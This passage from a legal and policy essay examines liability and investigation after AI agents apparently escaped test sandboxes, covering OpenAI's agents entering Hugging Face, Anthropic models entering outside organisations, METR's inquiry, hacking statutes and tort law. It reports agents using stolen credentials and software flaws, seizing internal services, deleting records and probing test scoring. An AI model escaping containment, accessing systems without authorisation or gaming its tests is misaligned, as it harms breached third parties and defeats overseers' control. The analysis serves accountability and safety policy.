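The terms of this inquiry are easy to criticise. Its dates exclude May, when an OpenAI team noticed unauthorised internet access, and the takeover of OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July. OpenAI's worst incident-response errors were failures to act on warnings, which the inquiry had no mandate to examine. It describes in detail what the agents did but gives little explanation of why nobody stopped them. OpenAI also redacted some of the context on an important subject, how it had trained and used the research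 model. If investigators soften their drafts to keep a company's goodwill, readers cannot tell by how much.

Still, the realistic alternative in July was probably no outside inquiry. METR had no legal right to enter OpenAI's offices, and memories would have faded and data disappeared while it waited for a better offer. The investigators published the terms, so readers can allow for them. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also disagreed with OpenAI on a central point. OpenAI's account emphasises agents searching for the test's solutions, but the investigators think understanding the scoring was the stronger motive, since many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible.

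The investigators were therefore reasonable to accept the terms. They call the exercise an excellent precedent, which is true of the data OpenAI shared but much less true of the scope. OpenAI chose the dates and excluded its own conduct, and if the next company does the same, it can cite this inquiry as accepted practice.

Anthropic has already agreed to somewhat better terms. It reports that its agreement with METR runs for eight weeks and can be extended. The agreement covers all four break-ins. METR may look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. Like OpenAI's, however, the agreement is voluntary.

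### METR's proposal and the example of aviation

Before the OpenAI inquiry, METR published a proposal for independent investigations of this kind. Six of the inquiry's seven questions closely resemble ones in the proposal. The inquiry left out three others from the proposal: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and what could correct it.

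The question about training concerns the root cause. OpenAI says that training had rewarded the research model for similar shortcuts, but no outsider has tested that explanation. Testing it would require the training records and a working copy of the model. Investigators might, for example, compare versions of the model from before and after it received those rewards. A company has good commercial reasons to refuse this access, because training methods are among its most valuable secrets.

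Aviation solved a similar problem by making investigation compulsory. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates civil aviation accidents. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the industry, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. It can enter a crash site, examine and test the wreckage, and subpoena witnesses and records. An airline or manufacturer may lend technical staff to an investigation, but the board leads it and excludes their lawyers and insurers. An investigator with these powers could have examined the events of May and 19 July at OpenAI even if the company objected, and would not have had to worry about whether the company would invite them back.

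The rules on evidence are just as important. Airliners must carry crash-resistant recorders, and after an accident the operator must preserve the wreckage and all relevant records for the board. An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer to keep the complete logs of an escape, and it should also require the developer to keep the model. At OpenAI, the investigators had to study the main model under suspicion entirely through its records, many of which had gaps.

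In aviation, a federal statute also bars the use of the board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages. Its investigators' factual reports remain available, so a bereaved family can use the measurements and test results but must prove fault with its own experts. This lets the board say frankly what it thinks went wrong without deciding who pays damages.

Unlike an airliner crash, an AI system's escape can go unnoticed. Two of the organisations that Claude entered had not noticed the intrusion, and an accident board cannot investigate an incident that nobody reports to it. A board for AI would have to rely on reporting duties, such as those that California, New York and Illinois have introduced, or on a right to search developers' logs without waiting for an incident. It would also need enough staff and computing power to analyse millions of records without using a model from a developer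 under investigation.

The United States has tried something similar for computer security with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022 and brought together officials and industry experts to study major incidents. The board could not compel anyone to give evidence, but in its 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service, it sharply criticised Microsoft's security culture. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025. A board without subpoena powers can evidently criticise a company bluntly if the company cooperates, but it also needs protection from the government in office.

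### Candour and liability

A company that investigates itself honestly may produce evidence for a lawsuit against it. In its July report, Anthropic lists precautions that it and Irregular could have taken, and says these measures could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. A plaintiff claiming negligence must show much the same thing, and American courts generally allow plaintiffs to use a defendant's own statements against it. Anthropic also wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. This is a sound attitude for engineers, but a cautious lawyer would have advised against publishing it, because Irregular might quote it in a dispute over who should pay.

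Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use safety improvements made after an accident to prove the defendant's negligence. Anthropic can therefore tighten its sandboxes after an escape without giving plaintiffs evidence of negligence. The rule does not usually cover a company's statements about what caused the accident.

Disclosure is even riskier when the victim has noticed nothing, because it alerts them that they might have a claim. Anthropic took this risk when it notified the two organisations it could reach. A less scrupulous developer could have fixed the connection and kept quiet, or never searched its logs. Although liability law is meant to reward care, in this situation it favours developers that don't investigate.

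Fear of lawsuits also affects what companies hand over later. California alleges that OpenAI resisted its subpoenas, and any developer that expects such a dispute has a reason to keep its investigators' conclusions out of writing. American companies often hire forensic experts through their lawyers, hoping that legal privilege will keep the results confidential, but this does not always work. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over the forensic report on its 2019 data breach, although its lawyers had commissioned it. Companies can respond by asking for less detailed reports, so everyone learns less from them.

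Confidential reporting is one remedy. Pilots can report their mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. Accidents and crimes are excluded. A similar system would suit near misses in AI. For example, Anthropic found that models had used various faults in its own sandboxes without compromising anything outside them, and other developers would benefit from knowing the details. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, however, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. Confidentiality is also unsuitable once an agent has entered somebody's network, because the victim has to know which passwords to change.

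A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it meets certain conditions, such as prompt reporting. If that protection covered damages, the developer's reward for reporting would come at the victim's expense. Hugging Face, for example, would have had to pay to rebuild its machines and hire outside experts. It makes more sense to reduce the civil penalties owed to the state and leave the victim's compensation unchanged.

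If the safe harbour required companies to notify those affected within ten days of discovery, Anthropic would have qualified in the Philadelphia case with a day to spare, even though the police waited 81 days to be notified. A deadline that starts at discovery does not address slow detection and may even encourage it. The safe harbour should therefore be open only to companies that monitor their agents continuously and keep the logs.

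Evidentiary privilege, which the aviation statute uses, is the most promising of these remedies because it protects opinions about causes but leaves the facts open to everyone. American law similarly lets a hospital share its analysis of a medical error with a patient safety organisation in confidence, while the patient can still obtain the medical records. In the OpenAI inquiry, such a privilege would have kept the investigators' conclusions out of a damages suit and left the transcripts available as evidence.

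But an AI company controls far more of the facts than an airline does. A crash leaves wreckage, and usually radar tracks and witnesses, while the developer's logs may be the only complete record of an escape. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs by luck, and other victims may have nothing. A privilege for the analysis would be unfair, and would mostly help the company hide its mistakes, unless victims had a right to the logs that concern them and the law punished developers for destroying or withholding those logs.

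None of these remedies would fully remove the incentive to conceal an escape. A developer that reports one still faces compensation claims, bad publicity and perhaps a delayed product. The remedies work best alongside a duty to report, with penalties for failing to report that outweigh the harm a developer suffers by reporting.

### The outside auditors in the White House accord

The US government has chosen a milder approach. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The White House later said that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

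Auditors could fill one of the gaps that METR had to leave. They could check safeguards before an escape, whereas METR arrived more than two weeks after one. At OpenAI, an auditor could check whether the promised controls exist, such as the company-wide tool for halting tests, ask to see a drill, and come back six months later. At Anthropic, an auditor could test whether the monitoring is good enough for the company to restore live internet access.

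An auditor is a poor substitute for an accident investigator, though. Auditors examine whether a company's controls meet a standard, and these standards will not be ready until a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Because the accord is voluntary, an auditor will see only what its client agrees to show, and it will have no power to demand records from a testing partner such as Irregular. The company also chooses the auditor and can replace it. METR admitted to weighing the goodwill of a company that paid it nothing, and a firm that depends on its client's fees will feel that pressure more strongly.

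## Whether computer-crime law reaches a company whose agent breaks in

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Soon after the July 2026 intrusion, the security expert Bruce Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under it. The main obstacle to a charge is that the Act punishes people who break into computers on purpose, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face.

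### Access, authorisation, damage and loss

The Act is section 1030 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. Four of its offences could plausibly fit an intrusion like the one in July.

| Provision | What the defendant must do | Required result | Longest prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" or exceeds authorised access | Obtains information from a protected computer | One year, or five in aggravated cases |
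| (a)(5)(A) | "knowingly causes the transmission" of a program, code or command | "intentionally causes damage" | Usually ten years if the harm is serious enough |
| (a)(5)(B) | "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" | "recklessly causes damage" | Five years if the harm is serious enough |
| (a)(5)(C) | The same as (a)(5)(B) | "causes damage and loss" | One year |

A protected computer includes any computer used in interstate commerce, which covers practically every machine on the internet.

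Lack of authorisation is the easiest element to prove. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023), a guide for the US Congress, explains that the Supreme Court treats authorisation as a gate that is either up or down. Hugging Face's public pages have no gate because anyone may view them, but the agents used stolen credentials and software flaws to reach internal systems that were closed to outsiders.

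The Act defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or information. Reading five datasets probably does not qualify, although it counts as obtaining information under (a)(2)(C). A prosecutor could instead point to the 41 production machines on which the agents ran commands. Berris cites a New York court that found damage where a computer no longer responded only to its owner's commands. Damage is easier to show in Anthropic's case, since one of its models deleted records from a company's database.

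The Act defines loss as "any reasonable cost to any victim", including the cost of responding to the offence and restoring systems. Hugging Face rebuilt machines and hired forensic specialists, so its loss almost certainly exceeded the $5,000 that several of the Act's provisions require.

It is less clear who accessed the computers. The Act's definition of "person" includes corporations but does not mention software, so a court would have to treat the agents' acts as someone else's. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, recently considered a similar question in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in the Amazon store. Amazon sued when Perplexity's shopping assistant accessed the store anyway, and won a preliminary injunction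 in March 2026.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, in the court's view, when a customer gives the assistant a task on Amazon's site, it is the customer who "accessed" Amazon's computers. The court stressed that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", in a passage quoted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026).

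The ruling protects developers whose customers direct the agent, but OpenAI was running its own agents, which put it in the customer's position. Unlike a Perplexity customer who asks for something from Amazon, though, nobody at OpenAI asked for anything from Hugging Face. The ruling therefore doesn't settle who accesses a computer when an agent goes somewhere its user never sent it.

### Whose intention could count

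*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) suggests that prosecutors could get round the problem of intent by relying on recklessness under (a)(5)(B). On this view, a company might be reckless if it tells a highly capable model to exploit software, switches off the safeguards and leaves some connection to the outside world.

There is decent evidence that OpenAI took a known risk. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, seldo notes that the paper introducing ExploitGym, which OpenAI employees co-wrote, came out on 11 May. It reported that agents looked for weaknesses beyond those they were assigned. GPT-5.5 completed 210 attacks, but 90 did not count because the model had exploited a flaw other than the assigned one. OpenAI's staff also had their own warnings in May, June and early July. Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Senator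 Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry in September, called the leadership's decisions "reckless".

But in (a)(5)(B) the word "recklessly" applies only to causing damage, and the access must still be intentional. OpenAI arguably ignored the risk that its agents would get out and enter other people's computers, which is a risk of unauthorised access. The theory therefore does not avoid the intent requirement, because a prosecutor would have to prove that someone intended that access before recklessness about the damage could matter.

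US courts normally establish a company's criminal intent by attributing to it the intentions of employees who act within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. A prosecutor would therefore look for someone at OpenAI who meant the agents to enter outside systems. The published evidence suggests that staff did not intend this, since they built a sandbox to keep the agents in and took the compromised service offline on 5 July.

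The restart on 7 July is the best evidence against OpenAI, because responders already knew that agents had seized an internal service, but it probably doesn't show that the company acted knowingly. Berris quotes a Senate report under which people act knowingly if they are aware that a result is "practically certain to follow" from their conduct, whether or not they want it. Staff who wrongly trusted a repaired sandbox may have been careless, but they were not practically certain that it would fail.

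Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) raises another possibility, wilful blindness, which lets courts treat people as knowing something they deliberately avoided finding out. The Supreme Court set a strict test in 2011, requiring that the defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI's worst errors look more like a failure to pass information between teams. That conclusion would change if, for example, messages showed that a manager had told staff not to check where the agents had been.

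The remaining option is to attribute the agents' own intentions to the company. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* argues that the models certainly meant to get into Hugging Face. It cites a paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who think the law should judge a system's intent by how it functions, regardless of whether it has a mind.

American companies already risk being guilty of offences they tried to stop their employees from committing. In 1972, for example, the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels for an antitrust offence although the employee responsible had acted against company policy. This weakens the objection that OpenAI would be guilty of something it had tried to prevent.

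A better objection is that courts would have to work out what a model believed. *When AI agents go rogue and breach security* (Martin, 2026) describes the Anthropic case in which a model mistook a real company for the fictional one in its exercise. A human who honestly made that mistake might lack the intent to enter without permission. Evidence of a model's beliefs would come mainly from its written reasoning, which can mislead. No court has yet decided how to assess an AI system's intent. Judges traditionally resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so they are unlikely to extend this one to a new kind of actor without a decision by Congress.

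### The Morris worm and the Porsche update

Schneier compared the July intrusion to the Morris worm of 1988, which he described as another experiment that escaped the lab. The resulting case, *United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991), is still a leading authority on intent under the Act.

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote a program that copied itself between computers to expose weaknesses in network security. He wanted it to spread quietly, so it checked whether a machine already had a copy. One time in seven it copied itself anyway, in case an administrator had faked the answer. Morris badly underestimated how often the program would repeat this check. Machines crashed across the country, and each site spent between $200 and more than $53,000 dealing with the program. Morris received three years' probation, community service and a fine of $10,050.

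Morris argued on appeal that he had not meant to cause any damage. The court held that the prosecution did not need to prove that he had, because "intentionally" in the statute applied only to the access. The analogy holds on this point. If OpenAI had sent its agents into Hugging Face on purpose, it could not defend itself by saying that it expected them to do no harm, or that they chose each step themselves.

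The analogy fails because the programs got out in different ways. Morris released the worm deliberately, from a computer at MIT to hide its origin, and he designed it to enter machines on which he had no account. He misjudged how fast it would spread, while OpenAI was wrong about whether its agents could leave at all.

If Morris had been testing the worm on an isolated network and it had escaped, the court's reasoning would have helped him. The court relied on a Senate report stating that Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access.

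In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), the owner of a 2011 Porsche sued the company, alleging that a remote software update had trapped the car's entertainment system in a cycle of restarts and drained its battery. According to Seyfarth's *Computers on Wheels* (2021), a federal court in Georgia let the claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act go ahead. The court held that access is intentional as long as it is not "a careless or inadvertent mistake".

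*Bowen* shows that a company can face a claim over an automated process whose effects it did not want, but the case is weak support for a claim against OpenAI. The owner claimed that Porsche had deliberately sent the update to the cars, or helped to send it, whereas OpenAI sent nothing to Hugging Face. The court also ruled only on whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. Porsche said it could not update those systems remotely, and Seyfarth later reported a proposed settlement. Even the lenient test in *Bowen* excludes careless access, which is roughly how OpenAI would describe its own conduct.

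### The civil action

Section 1030(g) lets anyone who suffers damage or loss "by reason of a violation" sue the violator for compensation or an injunction. The victim must show one of five listed kinds of harm, such as a physical injury, a threat to public safety or a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Damage to ten or more computers is an aggravating factor in criminal cases under the Act, but does not entitle a victim to sue. Hugging Face would therefore have to rely on its costs, and could recover only economic damages. It has two years to sue, until about July 2028.

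A civil case is easier to prove than a criminal one because the plaintiff needs to show only that its account is more likely than not. But it must still prove a violation, which for the offences most relevant here requires intentional access. Hugging Face would face much the same difficulty as a prosecutor. Its one advantage is that it could demand OpenAI's internal messages in pre-trial discovery if its claim survived a motion to dismiss.

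The subsection also bars claims for "negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware", an exclusion Congress added in 2001. Hugging Face therefore could not use the Act to sue OpenAI for carelessly building an insecure sandbox or training a badly behaved model, although those are its most natural complaints. A claim that staff carelessly kept a test running after a warning might fall outside the exclusion, since it concerns how OpenAI used the software, but it would still lack the required element of intentional access.

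The exclusion applies only to claims under this Act. In ImmuniWeb's *Excuses Like ‘AI Did It’ Don’t Exist*, the security executive Ilia Kolochenko argues that existing US and UK law probably makes the operator liable for damages when an AI system breaks out and breaches a third party. He may well be right, but the liability would have to come from ordinary negligence or another branch of law.

### Executive Order 14409 and the cases so far

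President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409*, on AI and security, on 2 June 2026, five weeks before the break-in. The order tells the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing section 1030 and the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. Those people include anyone "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data or information" that is later used for an unlawful purpose.

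Cohen and colleagues think the order may create new risks for companies that test agents with reduced safeguards. It could make prosecutors more interested in such cases, but it does not change the elements of the offence. Its wording fits a criminal who uses AI as a tool much better than a developer that loses control of a test. Most of the order is about working with AI companies, including a voluntary scheme that gives the government early access to their models.

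Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but no federal charge against OpenAI appears to have followed. A conviction might not cost the company much in fines. The usual maximum fine for a corporation convicted of a federal felony is $500,000, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is higher. Damage to the company's reputation and government business could matter far more.

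One private lawsuit relies on hacking law. On 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law, alleging that the company broke the state's computer-access law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST asks the court to forbid OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation, but does not seek damages. Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

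LASST also cites a California statute, AB 316, that stops a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. But LASST must still prove that OpenAI broke the computer-access law, which requires the defendant to have acted knowingly. An injunction would be of limited help, because California courts punish only wilful disobedience as contempt. If OpenAI's agents escaped again by accident, the parties would have to argue about intent again.

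State governments have mostly turned to laws other than computer-crime statutes. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer-protection law. California's suit of 16 November alleges public nuisance and unfair competition. Using these laws is sensible if a state can't show that anyone meant to break in.

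### The British gap and a possible release offence

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar gap. The basic offence in section 1 requires a person to intend to secure access that they know is unauthorised. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), doubts that OpenAI's conduct would meet this test. More serious offences in the Act cover recklessness about impairing a computer or causing serious damage, but only if the person knows that the act itself is unauthorised. As in American law, recklessness about the consequences is not enough without a deliberate intrusion.

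Mishcon de Reya asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system capable of causing real-world cyber harm should be an offence, but does not draft one. Under English law, people are generally reckless if they know of a risk and unreasonably take it, while they can be negligent without having noticed the risk. On the July facts, a court trying a recklessness charge would probably concentrate on what the people who approved the restart knew and whether it was reasonable to go ahead. A negligence charge could also cover the advice on 27 June to let the test continue, even if the on-call staff saw no danger.

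There is a good case for such an offence. It would apply to the decision that created the danger, so nobody would need to attribute intentions to software. It would also allow punishment when the victim's losses are too small to influence a large developer. The law already treats some other dangerous activities this way. In the United States, a company can commit a crime by negligently discharging pollutants into a river, and in Britain an employer can commit a crime by exposing the public to avoidable safety risks.

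The main objection to prosecution is that it would deter safety testing. Above the Law compares testing a model without its safeguards to taking the brakes off a car for a crash test. A company that never ran such tests would avoid this risk of prosecution but might sell a more dangerous product. The British government's AI Security Institute had an incident in August 2026, during a test in which it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the model providers' cyber safeguards. GitHub, a platform for sharing software, reportedly confirmed a breach of its terms, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Officials might be reluctant to run such a test again if a mistake could be a crime.

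Uncertainty about hacking law already worries outside researchers. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Albert, Penney and Kumar discuss a call by 23 AI experts to legally protect people who test AI systems in good faith. The concern is mostly for researchers who test a company's model without its permission. Protecting them from that company is reasonable, but it does not justify exposing a third party's servers to a badly contained test.

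The objection is much stronger against a negligence offence than against one limited to recklessness. Agents that find unknown flaws are difficult to contain, and competent people will sometimes fail. The threat of prosecution for an honest mistake would also give companies another reason not to look for past escapes.

A narrower offence could apply to people who know that an agent has escaped, or is likely to, and unreasonably let it continue. It should cover commercial releases as well as tests, so that a developer gains nothing by skipping the tests. Careful testers would face little risk of prosecution, particularly if they followed Cohen and colleagues' advice to record the risks, the containment measures and who approved them. The offence would still not cover a company whose staff never connected the warnings, as seems to have happened at OpenAI before July. Fines for inadequate monitoring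 would suit that failure better than a criminal trial.

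## A breached company's claim for damages: negligence, strict liability and insurance

The federal hacking statute offers a breached company little if nobody intended the break-in, so the company would probably have to rely on an ordinary tort claim. Suppose an AI developer in California is testing an agent that escapes and spends two days inside a software company's servers, where it reads files and copies passwords but deletes nothing. The company sues the developer for $3 million: $2 million spent on replacement machines, new credentials and forensic specialists, and $1 million in sales lost while its service was offline. Suppose also that the developer had the same warnings as OpenAI, from the unauthorised internet access in May to the takeover of an internal service in early July, and likewise restarted its tests.

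### Duty, breach and causation

The breached company's claim does not fail merely because it and the developer are strangers. California's Civil Code, as summarised in a California Legislature analysis, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property. A driver owes this duty to every pedestrian, and a developer presumably owes it to anyone its agent might physically hurt. The breached company's claim is harder because it has lost only money, which courts treat differently from physical injury.

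American judges often assess breach with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner was careless if the burden of a precaution (B) was less than the probability of an accident (P) times the resulting loss (L), or B < PL. Suppose keeping the tests off for two more weeks would have cost the developer $200,000. If the chance of another escape was 1%, the expected loss was 1% of $3 million, or $30,000, and restarting the tests was reasonable. But if the takeover of the internal service should have led the developer to put the chance at 20%, the expected loss was $600,000, and it should have waited. A jury would not have such exact figures, but earlier warnings would affect its judgement in the same way.

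The developer might reply that the people who approved the restart had never heard about the events of May. That would help against a criminal charge, which requires someone to have had a guilty mind. But in a negligence case, courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learned in the course of their jobs, and failing to pass on a warning can itself be careless.

The developer might also argue that its rivals tested agents in similar ways. It could point to Anthropic, which ran tests in environments that were connected to the internet by mistake. Courts consider industry practice but can still find it negligent. In 1932 Hand's court held the owners of two tugs liable for not having working radios, although most tugs had none, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

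Most of the evidence of carelessness is in the developer's files. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes the law professor Anat Lior, who thinks a plaintiff can sometimes prove fault without it. If a self-driving car runs a red light, she says, a court may infer fault from that alone. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to apply this reasoning to any model whose behaviour closely resembles a crime. The plaintiff could then put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. He expects most such plaintiffs would find the evidence anyway, but only after an expensive search that weakens their position in settlement talks.

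This seems fair for break-ins, as long as the jury can reject the inference. A careful developer whose agent found an unknown flaw could use its records to defend itself, which gives it a reason to keep good ones.

To prove causation, the company must show that it would not have been harmed if the developer had taken reasonable care. This is fairly easy if the complaint is that the developer restarted the tests, because the agent could not have got out while they were off. It is harder if the complaint is poor monitoring, because the company must also show that someone would have acted on the alarm. For that claim, it needs evidence such as OpenAI's estimate that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

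The harm must also be of a foreseeable kind, but courts don't usually ask whether the defendant could have predicted the exact sequence of events. Lior told Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, that tort law is disrupted if nobody can foresee how AI will fail. In *Acting with AI*, however, Yao (2026) attributes to her the argument that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even if particular ones are not. Once an agent has taken over one service without permission, an intrusion into another is foreseeable on almost any view.

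The developer can try to reduce the award by arguing that the breached company was partly at fault. Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings that nobody connected in time. If a California jury put 20% of the fault on a company that had made the same mistake, the $3 million would fall to $2.4 million.

### A loss that consists only of money

An English case from 1973 illustrates the main obstacle to such a claim. Workmen carelessly cut the power cable to a steel factory. The court let the factory recover for damage to the metal in its furnace (£368) and the lost profit on that metal (£400). It refused £1,767 for four further batches that the factory could not melt while the power was off, because this was what lawyers call pure economic loss, meaning that it did not result from damage to the factory's property.

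American courts apply a similar rule. Ramakrishnan cites a 1927 decision in which the US Supreme Court denied compensation to a company that could not use a steamboat it had hired because a dry dock had damaged the propeller. The California Supreme Court took the same approach in 2019, after natural gas had leaked from a storage well near Los Angeles for almost four months. It held that nearby businesses could not recover from the gas company in negligence for the income they lost when residents moved out. The judges worried that if local shops could sue, their suppliers might be next, and that there would be no sensible place to stop.

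The breached company would have a good argument that, unlike the shop, it is not a bystander. An intruder took control of its own machines, and the number of companies an agent breaks into is limited. It might also claim that altered machines or data are damaged property, though courts disagree about whether data counts. Some courts have made exceptions for careless data security. In 2018, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court let hospital employees sue their employer after criminals stole their personal data. But that employer had collected the data from the employees, while the developer here had no dealings with the breached company. A California court could well dismiss the claim.

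A breached company might instead sue for trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's movable property. The California Supreme Court restricted this tort in 2003, in a case about a former Intel employee who had sent critical emails to thousands of the company's staff. The court held that the time and money Intel had spent trying to block the emails did not count, because they had neither damaged its computers nor impaired their working. An agent that seizes administrator control or stops a machine working does more than those emails did, but one that only reads files might not. The tort also requires intentional interference, so the company would again have to find someone who meant the agent to enter.

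Ramakrishnan discusses a very similar gap, in which a model repeatedly accesses a company's database without damaging anything, but the company has to spend heavily to protect itself. His general remedy is a new duty in negligence, which would require developers to take care not to create and release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a human took them. The victim could then recover economic losses without proving that anyone intended the break-in, but would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

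He finds some support in a 2023 decision by New York's highest court, which let an outsider defrauded by an investment bank's employee sue the bank for negligent supervision, even though the loss was purely financial. The bank allegedly knew, or should have known, from the employee's earlier conduct that he might commit the fraud. A developer that restarts a test after its agents have seized an internal service is in a similar position. This duty is probably the best remedy available to the courts, because it compensates the owner of the breached servers without allowing claims from every business that lost trade. But courts should apply it to tests as well as to "releasing" a model, since the July escape happened before any release of the research model.

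A breached company may be able to sue for breach of contract, which would not require proof of negligence. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, and online platforms commonly forbid their customers to enter systems without permission. A claim under such a term would depend on the term's wording and on any limit to damages. A victim that has no contract with the AI's operator can claim only in tort.

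### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It applies to civil cases against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The text in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025) bars the defendant from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The same statute lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A developer may still argue that nobody could have foreseen the flaw its agent found, or that the breached company ignored its own alarms. It can also present much of its argument about autonomy as evidence on foreseeability. The statute's bar on the autonomy defence is most useful against the claim that an agent's independent choice breaks the chain of responsibility between the developer's carelessness and the harm.

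AB 316 solves a fairly small problem for the breached company. The company still has to prove duty, carelessness and causation, and the statute does not address economic loss. Yao notes that the statute also leaves open how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer.

### The position in English law

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement that Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted. It covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. The statement does not bind the courts, but few English cases exist on the subject and judges will probably take it seriously.

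The taskforce thinks existing law is adequate. AI has no legal personality, so a claim must be against a person or company. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The outcome depends heavily on the system's capabilities and on how closely someone supervised it, or should have. A developer that restarted its tests after the warnings of early July would struggle to argue that another escape was unforeseeable.

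The taskforce is more lenient when someone else misuses a model or uses it in an unexpected way. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the developer of a general-purpose model would then rarely owe a duty of care. It might owe one if it had created a "source of danger", for example by knowing that its model could cause certain kinds of harm and not building in suitable safeguards. The taskforce compares developers to knife makers, who know that some customers will commit crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because a misused model can do far more damage than a knife. The comparison is even weaker for a test, where the developer runs the agent itself.

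According to A&O Shearman, English courts may also draw inferences against a defendant that failed to keep the relevant records. That would help a company whose only evidence is in the developer's logs.

Economic loss is again the weak point of the claim. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?*, which discusses the taskforce's earlier draft, explains that claims for such loss generally need a "special relationship" in which one party has assumed responsibility to the other. A developer has no such relationship with a stranger whose server its agent enters. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* applies the statement to the July incident and concludes that autonomy creates no gap in liability. That is true of fault, but a breached company that proves fault could still recover little.

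### Reservoirs, tigers and explosives

Under strict liability, the company would not have to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Product liability is a poor fit for a model that is still being tested, but three older doctrines concern dangerous things that escape.

In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner had a reservoir built, and the water burst through disused mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The owner had not been careless, but he had to pay for the damage. Under the rule from this case, anyone who brings something onto their land that is likely to do harm if it escapes is liable for the damage if it does, even if they were not at fault. On a first reading, the rule seems to fit an AI system kept in a sandbox.

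The rule's details fit less well, because English judges have since confined it to extraordinary uses of land and to claimants with an interest in the land affected. The dangerous thing itself must also escape. In 2012 the Court of Appeal rejected a claim over a fire at a tyre fitter's premises because the fire had spread to the neighbouring property but the tyres had not. In the Anthropic break-ins, the models likewise stayed on the computers where Anthropic had put them and only sent commands to other people's computers.

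An English case from 1965 is an even closer parallel. A virus allegedly escaped from a research institute that studied foot-and-mouth disease and infected nearby cattle. The authorities closed the local markets, and a firm of auctioneers sued the institute for its lost business. The claim failed under *Rylands* because the firm had no interest in any land the virus had reached, and in negligence because its loss was purely economic. The breached company is better placed than the auctioneers, since the agent entered its machines. But for a *Rylands* claim to succeed, a court would have to treat a server as land or extend a rule that British judges have spent decades narrowing.

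Lior prefers to compare AI to a tiger. She told Douglas that if a tiger gets out and bites someone, its owner is liable however careful they were. The comparison reflects how hard it is to control something that acts on its own. But tigers are always dangerous and hardly anyone keeps one, while more than a billion people use AI, mostly without incident.

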